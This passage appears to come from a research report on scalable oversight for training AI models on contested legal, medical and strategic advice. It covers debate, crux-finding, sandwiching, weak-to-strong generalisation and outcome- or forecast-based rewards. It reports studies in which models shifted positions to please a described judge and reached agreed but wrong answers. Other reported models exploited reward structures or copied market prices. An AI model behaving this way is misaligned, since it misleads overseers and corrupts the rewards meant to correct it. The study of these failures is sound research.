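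Another possible defence is to change the rules of the debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute, assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater tries to prove a claim, and the opponent may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. With ideal debaters, the claim wins only if some argument for it survives any such set of errors. A legal memo that depends on one doubtful reading of a contract would probably lose, while one with several independent grounds might survive.

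It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the share that judges get wrong. Judges might get 1% of the legal questions they normally see wrong, but most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. The institute acknowledges this problem but has not solved it. A true claim could also lose because it lacks a robust argument, as in prover-estimator debate.

### Debates with no answer key

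These defences assume there is an error to correct. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human judgement, explicitly assumes that someone could in theory know how good the model's output is. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI.

Even test sets with answer keys contain some unclear questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about common misconceptions in which the judge chose wrongly. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer. Whether a company "should" settle a lawsuit is similarly ambiguous, because "should" can mean choosing the lowest average cost or avoiding the worst loss.

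In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their views several times, varying the wording, and kept 145 scenarios on which the models' answers stayed the same. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker Anthropic model, as the judge.

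Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's usual view, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when no judge was described. Nobody had trained them to win these debates, so a reward for winning might strengthen this tendency. A model trained this way with a cautious lawyer as judge could learn to recommend settling before it had considered the case.

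The order of speaking also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second in five of the six pairings. People may have the opposite bias. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, they were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Having both sides write at the same time, then showing their arguments in both orders, removes most of this bias.

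Models won more often when they defended their own views, but when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those the models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the wins as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on the same scenario, regardless of the debaters, so a model defending a view the judge also held would usually win even with a weaker argument.

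Another judge might have favored the other side just as consistently. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), panels of LLM judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of their decisions about debates between LLMs. The researchers considered the panels too unreliable to use as support for the paper's main conclusions.

When experts disagree about the right answer, win rates can't show how accurate a judge's verdicts are, because there is no agreed answer to check them against. A debater that wins 70% of its debates may have better evidence, a more persuasive style or a judge who agrees with it. The average win rate across all debaters is always 50%, because each debate has one winner and one loser, so it can't show whether debates inform or mislead the judge.

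### Looking for the crux

A debater loses reward by admitting that its opponent has a point, even when the admission would help the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried removing this incentive. Their method borrows from mediation and looks for the *crux*, a premise or step in the reasoning on which the two positions turn. It works as follows:

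1. Two models answer the same question independently, and the process continues only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies a crux.
3. Each model reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

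The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from three sets with answer keys. On every question, one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judge averaged 62.1% accuracy after this process and 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could change its answer.

Debate was easy to beat here, since picking one of the two answers at random would be right half the time. Showing the judge arguments that the two models made independently produced 57.0% accuracy. With one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, independent arguments did better than the collaborative method, by 59.3% to 56.5%. The stronger model in each pair initially gave the right answer in 64.6% of cases, so always choosing its initial answer would have beaten every method.

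The judge also contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. More than a third of those answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases *agreement traps*, and only an answer key revealed them. Their method helped the weakest judges most, while debate did slightly better with stronger ones.

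The experiment involved no training, and the researchers assumed that both models were honestly looking for the truth. Rewarding the models for the judge's approval could undermine that assumption. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer both models agree on, they can earn the reward most easily by agreeing quickly, whether or not the answer is right.

### What the five litigators could settle

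Both methods would be more useful to the five litigators if they first split the question into parts. Suppose the company can settle for $2 million. If it goes to trial and loses, it will pay $6 million in damages, and the trial itself will cost $500,000 whoever wins. With S for the settlement, C for the cost of the trial and D for the damages, the two options cost the same on average when the chance of losing is

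$$p^*=\frac{S-C}{D}=\frac{2-0.5}{6}=25\%$$

The three litigators who favour settling might put the chance of losing at 35%, which makes the average cost of a trial $2.6 million. The two who favour trial might put the chance at 20%, which makes the average cost $1.7 million. If they searched for the crux, they would ask whether the chance is above or below 25%, and then why their estimates differ.

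The reason might be an earlier ruling that the three expect the court to follow. A debate could expose a mistake about what that ruling decided. If one side says it covers contracts like the company's, the other can quote the passage that excludes them, and the judge can read it. But no precedent settles the legal point in this case, so a debate can at most establish which earlier rulings are relevant and how closely they match the case.

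Disputes about costs are easier to narrow. The litigators can compare bills from similar trials and check whether each estimate includes expert witnesses and an appeal. An opponent in a debate has a good reason to point out a missing item, while a collaborative discussion makes it easier for whoever left it out to admit the mistake.

Debate can only partly settle the odds. The two who favour trial could change the others' estimates by sharing what they know about the key witness, but some uncertainty would remain even if all five knew everything about the case. *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes* (2025) estimates that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could come out differently depending on which judges hear them. Lawyers can't remove this uncertainty through debate before they know who the judges will be. A debate can test the reasons for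 an estimate of 20% or 35%, but winning the debate doesn't show that a side's estimate is accurate.

Suppose the litigators eventually agree that the company has a 20% chance of losing. Going to trial is then $300,000 cheaper on average, but one time in five it costs $6.5 million. A company with $100 million in the bank can easily take that chance. One with $5 million might not survive a loss, and its owners could reasonably pay the extra $300,000 to avoid the risk. For a company between these extremes, two lawyers can agree on every fact and still give different advice.

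Neither method can settle that disagreement. A debate verdict would depend on the judge's own attitude to risk. A more varied jury would change the vote count but, unlike in a dispute about facts, wouldn't bring the verdict closer to a right answer. The collaborative method might still produce an agreement if one model adopted the other's attitude. Without an answer key, nobody could identify this as an agreement trap, and the model would learn to present one attitude to risk as legal advice.

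The developer can avoid this by including the client's attitude to risk in the question. If the file shows that the company can't survive a loss of more than $4 million, the judge can check whether the memo respects that limit. If the file doesn't cover the client's attitude, the judge can reward a memo that explains the 25% threshold and includes a question about how large a loss the company could bear. The debaters can still argue about the precedents, the costs and the reasons for the odds, but neither gains by persuading the judge to be bolder or more cautious than the client.

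## Splitting the task, assisted critique and transfer from checkable tasks

The litigators' dispute became easier to manage once they separated the odds, the costs and the client's attitude to risk. When nobody can judge a whole answer, developers can similarly have different people check different parts. They can also give one overseer a model that points out flaws, or train on tasks a program can check and rely on the skill carrying over to law, medicine and strategy.

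### Checking an answer in pieces

Suppose a memo advising the company to settle depends on ten claims. An accountant can check the damages estimate, a court clerk the filing deadline, and a contract specialist the reading of a disputed clause. Similarly, a radiologist, a pharmacist and a cardiologist can each check part of a treatment plan for the patient with the small lung clot.

Two proposals from 2018 build training signals this way. *Iterated amplification* combines answers to easier questions into an answer to a harder one, then trains a model on the result. *Recursive reward modelling* trains models to help people grade a model's work. For example, one model might learn to check citations and another to calculate damages. A lawyer who uses both can grade whole memos. Those grades then train a model that helps with a larger task, such as a company's legal strategy.

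Small errors add up, however. If each claim that passes its check has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Errors are rarely independent. If all ten claims rely on the same contract, and the only possible error is that someone filed the wrong version, the claims are true or false together. The chance that all ten are true is then 95%, the same as for each claim alone. If no two claims are ever wrong at the same time, that chance is 50%. The specialists can't narrow this range by checking their own claims more carefully, because the chance depends on how the claims are connected.

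Shared errors have the opposite effect when several pieces of evidence support one conclusion. Suppose the odds are even that the two companies intended a clause to cap damages, and ten pieces of evidence each double those odds. If the evidence is independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten are accounts of one person's recollection, they count as no more than one piece of evidence, and the probability is at most 67%.

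*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding checks has a drawback. In their method, a person checks parts of a model's argument one at a time and rejects the whole claim as soon as one part fails. Each check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake.

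Suppose a memo has 20 citations, one of which doesn't support it. A careful reviewer who checks ten at random finds the bad one half the time, and one who checks all 20 always finds it. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound citations, a memo with no bad citations passes ten checks 82% of the time and 20 checks only 67% of the time. The method covers only claims that are definitely true or false, so it works for the citations but not for the memo's advice to settle.

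### Combining correlated evidence

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody has a good way to combine the results after a task is split into parts. They consider a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of this work consists of what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

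Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that an overall safety assessment must combine many uncertain findings. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together. The agents that wrote them may also share weights and training data, and their human reviewers may share biases. Treating the papers as independent would then produce far too much confidence, even if each paper reported its uncertainty correctly. Debate and recursive reward modelling are methods for dividing a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither can combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

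The same problem arises when copies of one model check the ten claims in a legal memo, but it is much less severe because a lawyer can trace how the claims depend on each other. That is hardly possible for hundreds of research papers.

Splitting the task may also leave some parts as hard to judge as before. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. The litigators can't do that when judging how much risk the client should accept. Splitting at least confines their disagreement to that question, so it doesn't affect the grades for the deadline or the damages.

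A summary of the argument, also called *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, drew several replies on the forum LessWrong. One commenter expects people to learn that AI-written research contains errors they can't locate, and to give it less weight. The main problem would then be weak evidence rather than false confidence.

Discounting weak evidence may protect someone who is reading research, but it doesn't protect a reward. If a developer halves every score because the evidence behind it is weak, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by also halves, so the adjusted scores don't change.

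Another commenter compared the problem to the way banks priced bundles of home loans before 2008. The banks estimated how likely the loans were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen, so better arithmetic would not have helped them predict what happened when prices fell.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems replied that developers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, but conceded that this "doesn't touch correlated-evidence aggregation". Another commenter had built prototypes of a display listing the assumptions and datasets that several findings share, but had not yet found a version worth using.

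None of these replies solves the problem, but the last suggests a partial remedy for professional work. If the specialists write down what each verdict relies on, a developer can see that six of the ten claims depend on one witness statement and have someone check that statement first. The list will still miss any dependence nobody has noticed.

### A model that points out flaws

With *assisted critique*, one overseer still judges the whole answer, but a critic model first lists the answer's possible flaws. The overseer checks them and gives a grade, which becomes the reward. Unlike a debater, the critic doesn't have to argue for a verdict.

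The evidence on this kind of help is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which models' explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A critique is safer when it points the overseer to something they can check, such as a clause in the contract, than when they must rely on the model's reasoning.

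When experts disagree on a point, a critique can strengthen the overseer's existing opinion. If the critic objects that a memo recommends settling despite a strong witness, a litigator who favours trial will count this as a flaw, but one who favours settling will not. Developers could limit the critic to flaws that both would recognise, such as a missed deadline or a misquoted ruling.

### Sandwiching

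*Sandwiching* tests whether help of this kind works. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and the name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who knows what they want but can't do the task or supervise the model without help, and an expert who takes part only at the end, to evaluate the outcome. The method succeeds to the extent that assisted non-experts supervise the model as well as experts would.

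One way to express this is as the share of the gap that the help closes:

$$G=\frac{A-U}{E-U}$$

Here U is the accuracy of unaided non-experts, A is their accuracy with help, and E is the experts' accuracy. If trainee lawyers judge memos correctly 60% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help, and experienced litigators do so 85% of the time, the help closes 60% of the gap.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions, some from academic subjects and some about long passages they had little time to read. Those who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than either the model alone or people working alone.

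More elaborate help has been less successful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which human judges given structured assistance had no overall advantage over those who could simply consult the model. In the second, the help included model-written research guidelines, many of which experts judged unhelpful. The model was also already highly accurate, which left little room for people to improve on it. The studies are therefore better evidence against these particular forms of help than against assistance in general, but they show that any new method should have to beat an ordinary conversation with the model.

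*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a related arrangement in medicine. An AI system called g-AMIE questioned simulated patients by text but left all individual medical advice to a primary care physician, who reviewed the case and authorised the decisions. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care practitioners did the same job under the same rule. The supervising physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations, which also outperformed those of both groups.

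The comparison may favour the AI, since clinicians normally give advice during a consultation and may be worse at withholding it. The overseers were already qualified, so the experiment shows that an AI can prepare a case well for a doctor. It did not test whether the AI's help lets a less qualified person judge as well as a doctor. In a sandwiching version, trainee doctors would authorise the decisions and specialists would grade them afterwards.

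### When the experts at the end disagree

Sandwiching requires a standard for the final check, and the formula has no definite value if experts disagree about what is correct. Suppose the five litigators judge 100 memos. They all agree on 60, and on the other 40 the same three oppose the same two. A trainee who always sides with the majority is right 100% of the time according to those three litigators and 60% according to the other two.

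Averaging doesn't solve this, because the trainee would outscore every litigator just by always siding with the majority, as the model judge did.

The test can still work with a different standard. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the expert judges how well the finished document matches what the user intended, not what the expert would have chosen. Litigators from both camps could judge whether a memo suits a client who has said it can't survive a loss of more than $4 million. They are more likely to agree on that question than on whether they themselves would settle.

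Another option is to have the trainees explain the best case for each side, and ask the litigators in each camp whether the account of their own view is accurate. This tests whether the model helps trainees understand the dispute, without requiring anyone to settle it. Trainees who explain both sides well could then grade memos on how fairly they present the disagreement.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on research problems whose results came out after the model's training data ended. For the small lung clot, researchers could wait for the monitoring trial to finish, then ask assisted non-experts to predict its result from the earlier evidence. The result would give researchers a single standard for grading answers about the disputed evidence, but not about how much bleeding risk a patient should accept.

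### Stronger models with weaker teachers

Developers may not need expert labels if a capable model can learn the right lesson from flawed ones. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in 2023. They trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and measured the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

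A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The strong models usually outperformed their teachers, so they were not merely copying the teachers' mistakes. But they recovered little of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like grading a memo.

The method is more promising for careless errors than for a consistent bias. If a junior lawyer misses deadlines at random, a strong model can learn the rule from the cases the lawyer got right. But if the lawyer always recommends settling when the law is unclear, the model will probably learn that pattern from the labels. The measure also requires correct labels for comparison, so it has the same difficulty as sandwiching when experts disagree.

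### Does skill in checkable tasks carry over?

Transfer avoids grading contested work altogether. The developer trains a model on mathematics, code and other tasks with verifiable rewards, and expects it to improve at legal or strategic advice too.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd argues that this is already happening. He says critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. In his view, models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, partly because skill carries over from checkable ones and partly because the usual training methods still work, only more slowly.

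Todd's main example from law is a set of realistic tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed none of them, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. The two scores appear to come from different versions of the test, so they may not be exactly comparable. Todd also cites a test from the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which experts and models score more than 1,000 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

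These gains are weak evidence of transfer, though, because AI companies also train models directly on professional work, with rubrics and human feedback. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about models' ability to write well, since people can judge most writing reliably and developers therefore had a usable reward for it. A clean test would be to train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, then have lawyers compare its memos with those of the original.

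METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides evidence that the skill only partly carries over. In its original tests, the length of task models could complete, measured by how long people needed, doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

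Results were much weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

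Todd and METR therefore disagree less than it seems. Both find that models lag on judgement and are getting better at it. The rate of improvement remains uncertain, and a few expert ratings on a rough scale can't measure it precisely.

Models also do worse on everyday work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Poor judgement may explain part of this difference, but so may the vague instructions and missing background that real assignments often have.

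### Separating knowledge from judgement

A model can get much better at professional work without getting better at judgement. In the company's lawsuit, it needs knowledge to find the relevant rulings, and reasoning to work out that settling for $2 million makes sense if the chance of losing is above 25%. It needs judgement to decide whether that chance is nearer 20% or 35%, given one witness and an unsettled point of law. A program can check much of the knowledge and reasoning, so verifiable rewards are most likely to improve those skills.

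In finance, it is easy to mistake fewer spreadsheet errors for better judgment. Todd quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026 but said four months later that agents did in hours or days what highly trained staff did in weeks or months. Todd also says that earlier AI models made too many spreadsheet errors to be useful. Fixing those errors would make a financial model far more valuable even if the AI were no better at choosing a realistic profit margin.

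METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) has the most relevant finding for strategy. Agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries. Although METR was studying the risks from these agents rather than their business advice, business and law also require modelling adversaries. A company entering Brazil has to predict how its rivals will respond, and a litigator has to predict what the other side will accept.

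Results from medicine suggest a similar gap. Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models on medical dilemmas. The models could often give the arguments on both sides, but their recommendations were no less consistent when physicians were divided.

Even in programming, passing the check doesn't guarantee good work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents on 18 real software tasks and found that they often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood. Current models are much stronger, but the distinction still applies in law, where a memo can have correct citations and arithmetic and still give the client poor advice.

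Training with verifiable rewards also does not reward the model for recognising that a question is open, because every training question has one accepted answer. A developer who relies on transfer should test this ability separately, for example by asking about the drug conviction with and without naming the court. If the question names Boston, the model should apply the First Circuit's rule. If the court has not ruled, the model should explain that the circuits are split.

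## Outcomes, forecasts and peer prediction as rewards

Even if a model trains on checkable tasks, people still have to judge its professional advice, and they may disagree. Developers could instead score some of that advice by what happens later, such as whether a patient has another clot, which side a court rules for, or whether a new branch makes money. But doctors, lawyers and managers see only some of the outcomes they would need, and those can mislead.

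### Medicine: the treatment not given

A doctor finds out how a patient did on one treatment, but never how the same patient would have done on the other. Comparing different patients can give the wrong answer, because doctors have reasons for treating some and not others.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of another clot, and doctors give it to 90% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones.

| Patients | Treated | Clots | Untreated | Clots |
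|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Low risk | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 46 (4.6%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

Treated patients have more clots overall because most of them were at high risk to begin with. A model rewarded on these totals would learn to withhold a drug that works.

The usual correction divides each outcome by the chance that such a patient would get that treatment:

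$$\hat R_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,t_i=t}\frac{r_i}{P(t\mid x_i)}$$

Here N is the total number of patients, r_i is 1 if patient i had a clot and 0 otherwise, and x_i is what the doctor knew about that patient. The clots among treated patients now count as 45/0.9 + 1/0.1, or 60, and those among untreated patients as 10/0.1 + 18/0.9, or 120. Dividing by the 2,000 patients gives clot rates of 3% with the drug and 6% without it.

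The correction works only if the records contain whatever influenced the doctors' treatment decisions. If doctors treated people because they looked unwell but didn't record that, the bias remains. A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the drug, but a trial isn't always feasible, as with the small lung clot.

### Law: the disputes that reach trial

Most legal disputes settle without a ruling. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are unusually close. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, reviews the argument and four decades of responses.

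In Priest and Klein's model, each case has a position on a line, such as how careless the defendant was. The plaintiff wins if the position is past a legal threshold. Each side estimates the position with some error, works out the plaintiff's chance of winning, and goes to trial if

$$P_p-P_d>\frac{C-S}{J}$$

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of that chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages.

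In the company's lawsuit, the damages are $6 million. If a trial costs each side $500,000 and settling costs nothing, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than about 17 percentage points higher than the company's. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the threshold, and the company's estimate of the case's position is one standard error more favourable to the company. The plaintiff then puts its chance of winning at 50%, and the company puts it at 16%. The plaintiff wants at least $2.5 million and the company will pay at most about $1.5 million, so they go to court.

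If the plaintiff instead thinks the case is two standard errors short of the threshold, the same disagreement about the facts produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%. The gap is too small to justify a trial, so the two sides settle.

This selection can badly skew a model trained on verdicts. Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 800 clearly favour the defendant, 100 clearly favour the plaintiff, and 100 are close calls that plaintiffs would win half the time. If half the close cases and 2% of the clear ones go to trial, plaintiffs win 27 of 68 trials, or about 40%. If every dispute had gone to trial, they would have won 15%.

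Klerman and Lee accept that tried cases differ from settled ones, which follows from nearly every model of litigation and agrees with most of the data. They are much more critical of Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs will win close to half of trials. The exact 50% result requires both sides to have the same amount at stake, and it holds only as their estimates become perfectly accurate, at which point nobody would go to trial. Most other models don't support the prediction, including those in which one side knows something the other doesn't.

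The evidence for the model is mixed. Chang tested it on about half a million observations from Taiwan and found strongly suggestive evidence in its favour, while Klerman and Lee describe the support across many studies as modest. They also reject Priest and Klein's claim that win rates at trial carry no information about the law or the quality of cases. Verdicts can therefore still be useful for training an AI system, if the developer accounts for which cases reach a verdict.

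A verdict also can't be used to grade advice to settle, because a client who settles never gets one. Rewarding the model for its clients' win rate in court would make this problem worse, because the model could raise that rate by recommending trial only for near-certain wins, even when a riskier case was worth fighting.

### Strategy: skill and luck

A company that opens in Brazil sees one history, and luck has a large effect on it. Suppose good strategic advice succeeds 60% of the time and worthless advice 50%. The number of independent decisions needed to tell them apart is about

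$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A company making ten such decisions a year would need 19 years to collect enough of them. Comparing two advisers whose success rates are both unknown takes about 390 decisions from each. An adviser with no skill has a 25% chance of at least 12 successes in 20 decisions.

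Luck would average out over thousands of unrelated decisions, so it doesn't by itself rule out training on outcomes. But few companies make that many major decisions, and a single recession can make dozens of those decisions turn out badly at once.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts avoid part of this problem. The company can follow only one of the recommendations in a GRPO group. But if the answers are probabilities that a rival will cut its prices by June, the developer can use the Brier score to score them all against what the rival does, whichever forecast the company believes.

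Much professional advice depends on forecasting, for example, whether a court will grant a motion by March or whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days. Forecasts that depend on a choice are harder to score. "We will make a profit if we open in Brazil" can be checked only if the company opens there.

Developers can train a model to forecast events that happened after its original training data ended, so they don't have to wait for the outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 artificial questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts,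 read later news to determine the outcomes.

Two studies from late 2026 trained models to search for evidence as well as state a probability. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the final forecast with the Brier score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a model judge to score the research and reasoning.

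| Study | Test questions | Before training | After training | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | – |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 | – | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues | 126 | 0.221 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The studies used different questions, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

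Training clearly helped in both Turtel studies. The 2025 model, combining seven forecasts, also beat o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that scored 0.202. The 2026 model beat an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 0.211, but before training the 2026 model was hardly better than always answering 50%.

Afifi and colleagues report that their model did better than four larger ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its lead over Claude was only 0.002, and both scored slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had chosen ones on which the betting market was undecided, but the market still did much better than the models, which couldn't see its prices. When the models were shown the prices, their scores moved close to the market's, which suggests that they were mostly copying it.

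Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised the forecasting score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested. On the post's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of such events that had happened in an earlier tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without background research in the prompt, training added only three points.

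The 2025 experiment also confirmed that GRPO can encourage exaggerated forecasts when it divides by the standard deviation. The division raised the share of the model's forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 7.9% to 39.3%, and many forecasts were then exactly 0 or 1.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Wrong reasoning has an even chance of being right on many yes-or-no questions, but it rarely produces the right name. The first reward was the earlier combination of correctness and the Brier score. Under it, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding another point for a correct answer raised that guess's average reward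 to 0.11 and cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

### Keeping the answers out

A model can score well at predicting past events if it has access to the outcomes. This *leakage* is common in legal research. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that most attempts to predict court decisions use judgments written after the outcome, so the text may reveal the result. A model trained on such text may be useless to a lawyer who has only the case file.

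News questions can also give away their answers, as more than 40% of the selected questions did in the study by Chandak and colleagues. Training on the questions without removing these answers made the model's forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The researchers had a model rewrite the faulty questions, deleted any that still contained the answer, and let the forecaster read only articles published at least a month before the event. They also used a fixed archive instead of a search engine, because websites update old pages and search rankings can reflect later events.

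Some leaks come from the choice of questions. "Will the company be sued before December?" can resolve as "yes" in March but can't resolve as "no" until December. If questions like this are collected in June, all the resolved ones will have the answer "yes". The 2025 study therefore tested its model only on questions whose original closing date had passed. It also trained on each question only once, because repeated training taught the model the outcomes.

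Afifi and colleagues needed stricter controls because their model searched the live web. They blocked betting sites, removed pages and sentences dated after the forecast, and had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, check what remained. But filters can remove legitimate evidence. In one published example, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The filter rejected two pages, and the model relied instead on articles about the 2024 election campaign. It wrote as if Trump had not yet won that election, then put the chance of a meeting at 20%. No meeting took place, so its penalty was only 0.04.

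### Good forecasts for bad reasons

Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasting attempts by advanced models and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The attempts covered only 30 questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how rewarding correct predictions can reinforce bad research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

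Chai and colleagues' judge therefore scored each stage of the work without knowing the outcome. It checked the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the running notes. Each stage received a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as inventing a fact. These scores provide a reward long before the event, but they have the same weaknesses as rubrics and model judges.

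Much of the improvement on the 126 Polymarket questions came from changes other than the rubric reward. Better note-taking lowered the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193, and imitating example research lowered it to 0.162. The rubric reward then lowered it to 0.147. On a second test of 229 questions, the rubric reward lowered the score more, from 0.192 to 0.151. A version trained with GRPO improved less on both tests, so the training algorithm also affected the result.

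One possible compromise is to use a rubric to reward sound research during training, then check the rubric against outcomes. If forecasts with high rubric scores are no more accurate than the rest, the rubric is measuring the wrong things.

### How well experts predict

Forecast questions also test the experts whose opinions a developer might otherwise use. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a real case and estimate their chance of reaching it. They later obtained the outcomes from 481 lawyers, only 56% of whom had reached their goal. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration.

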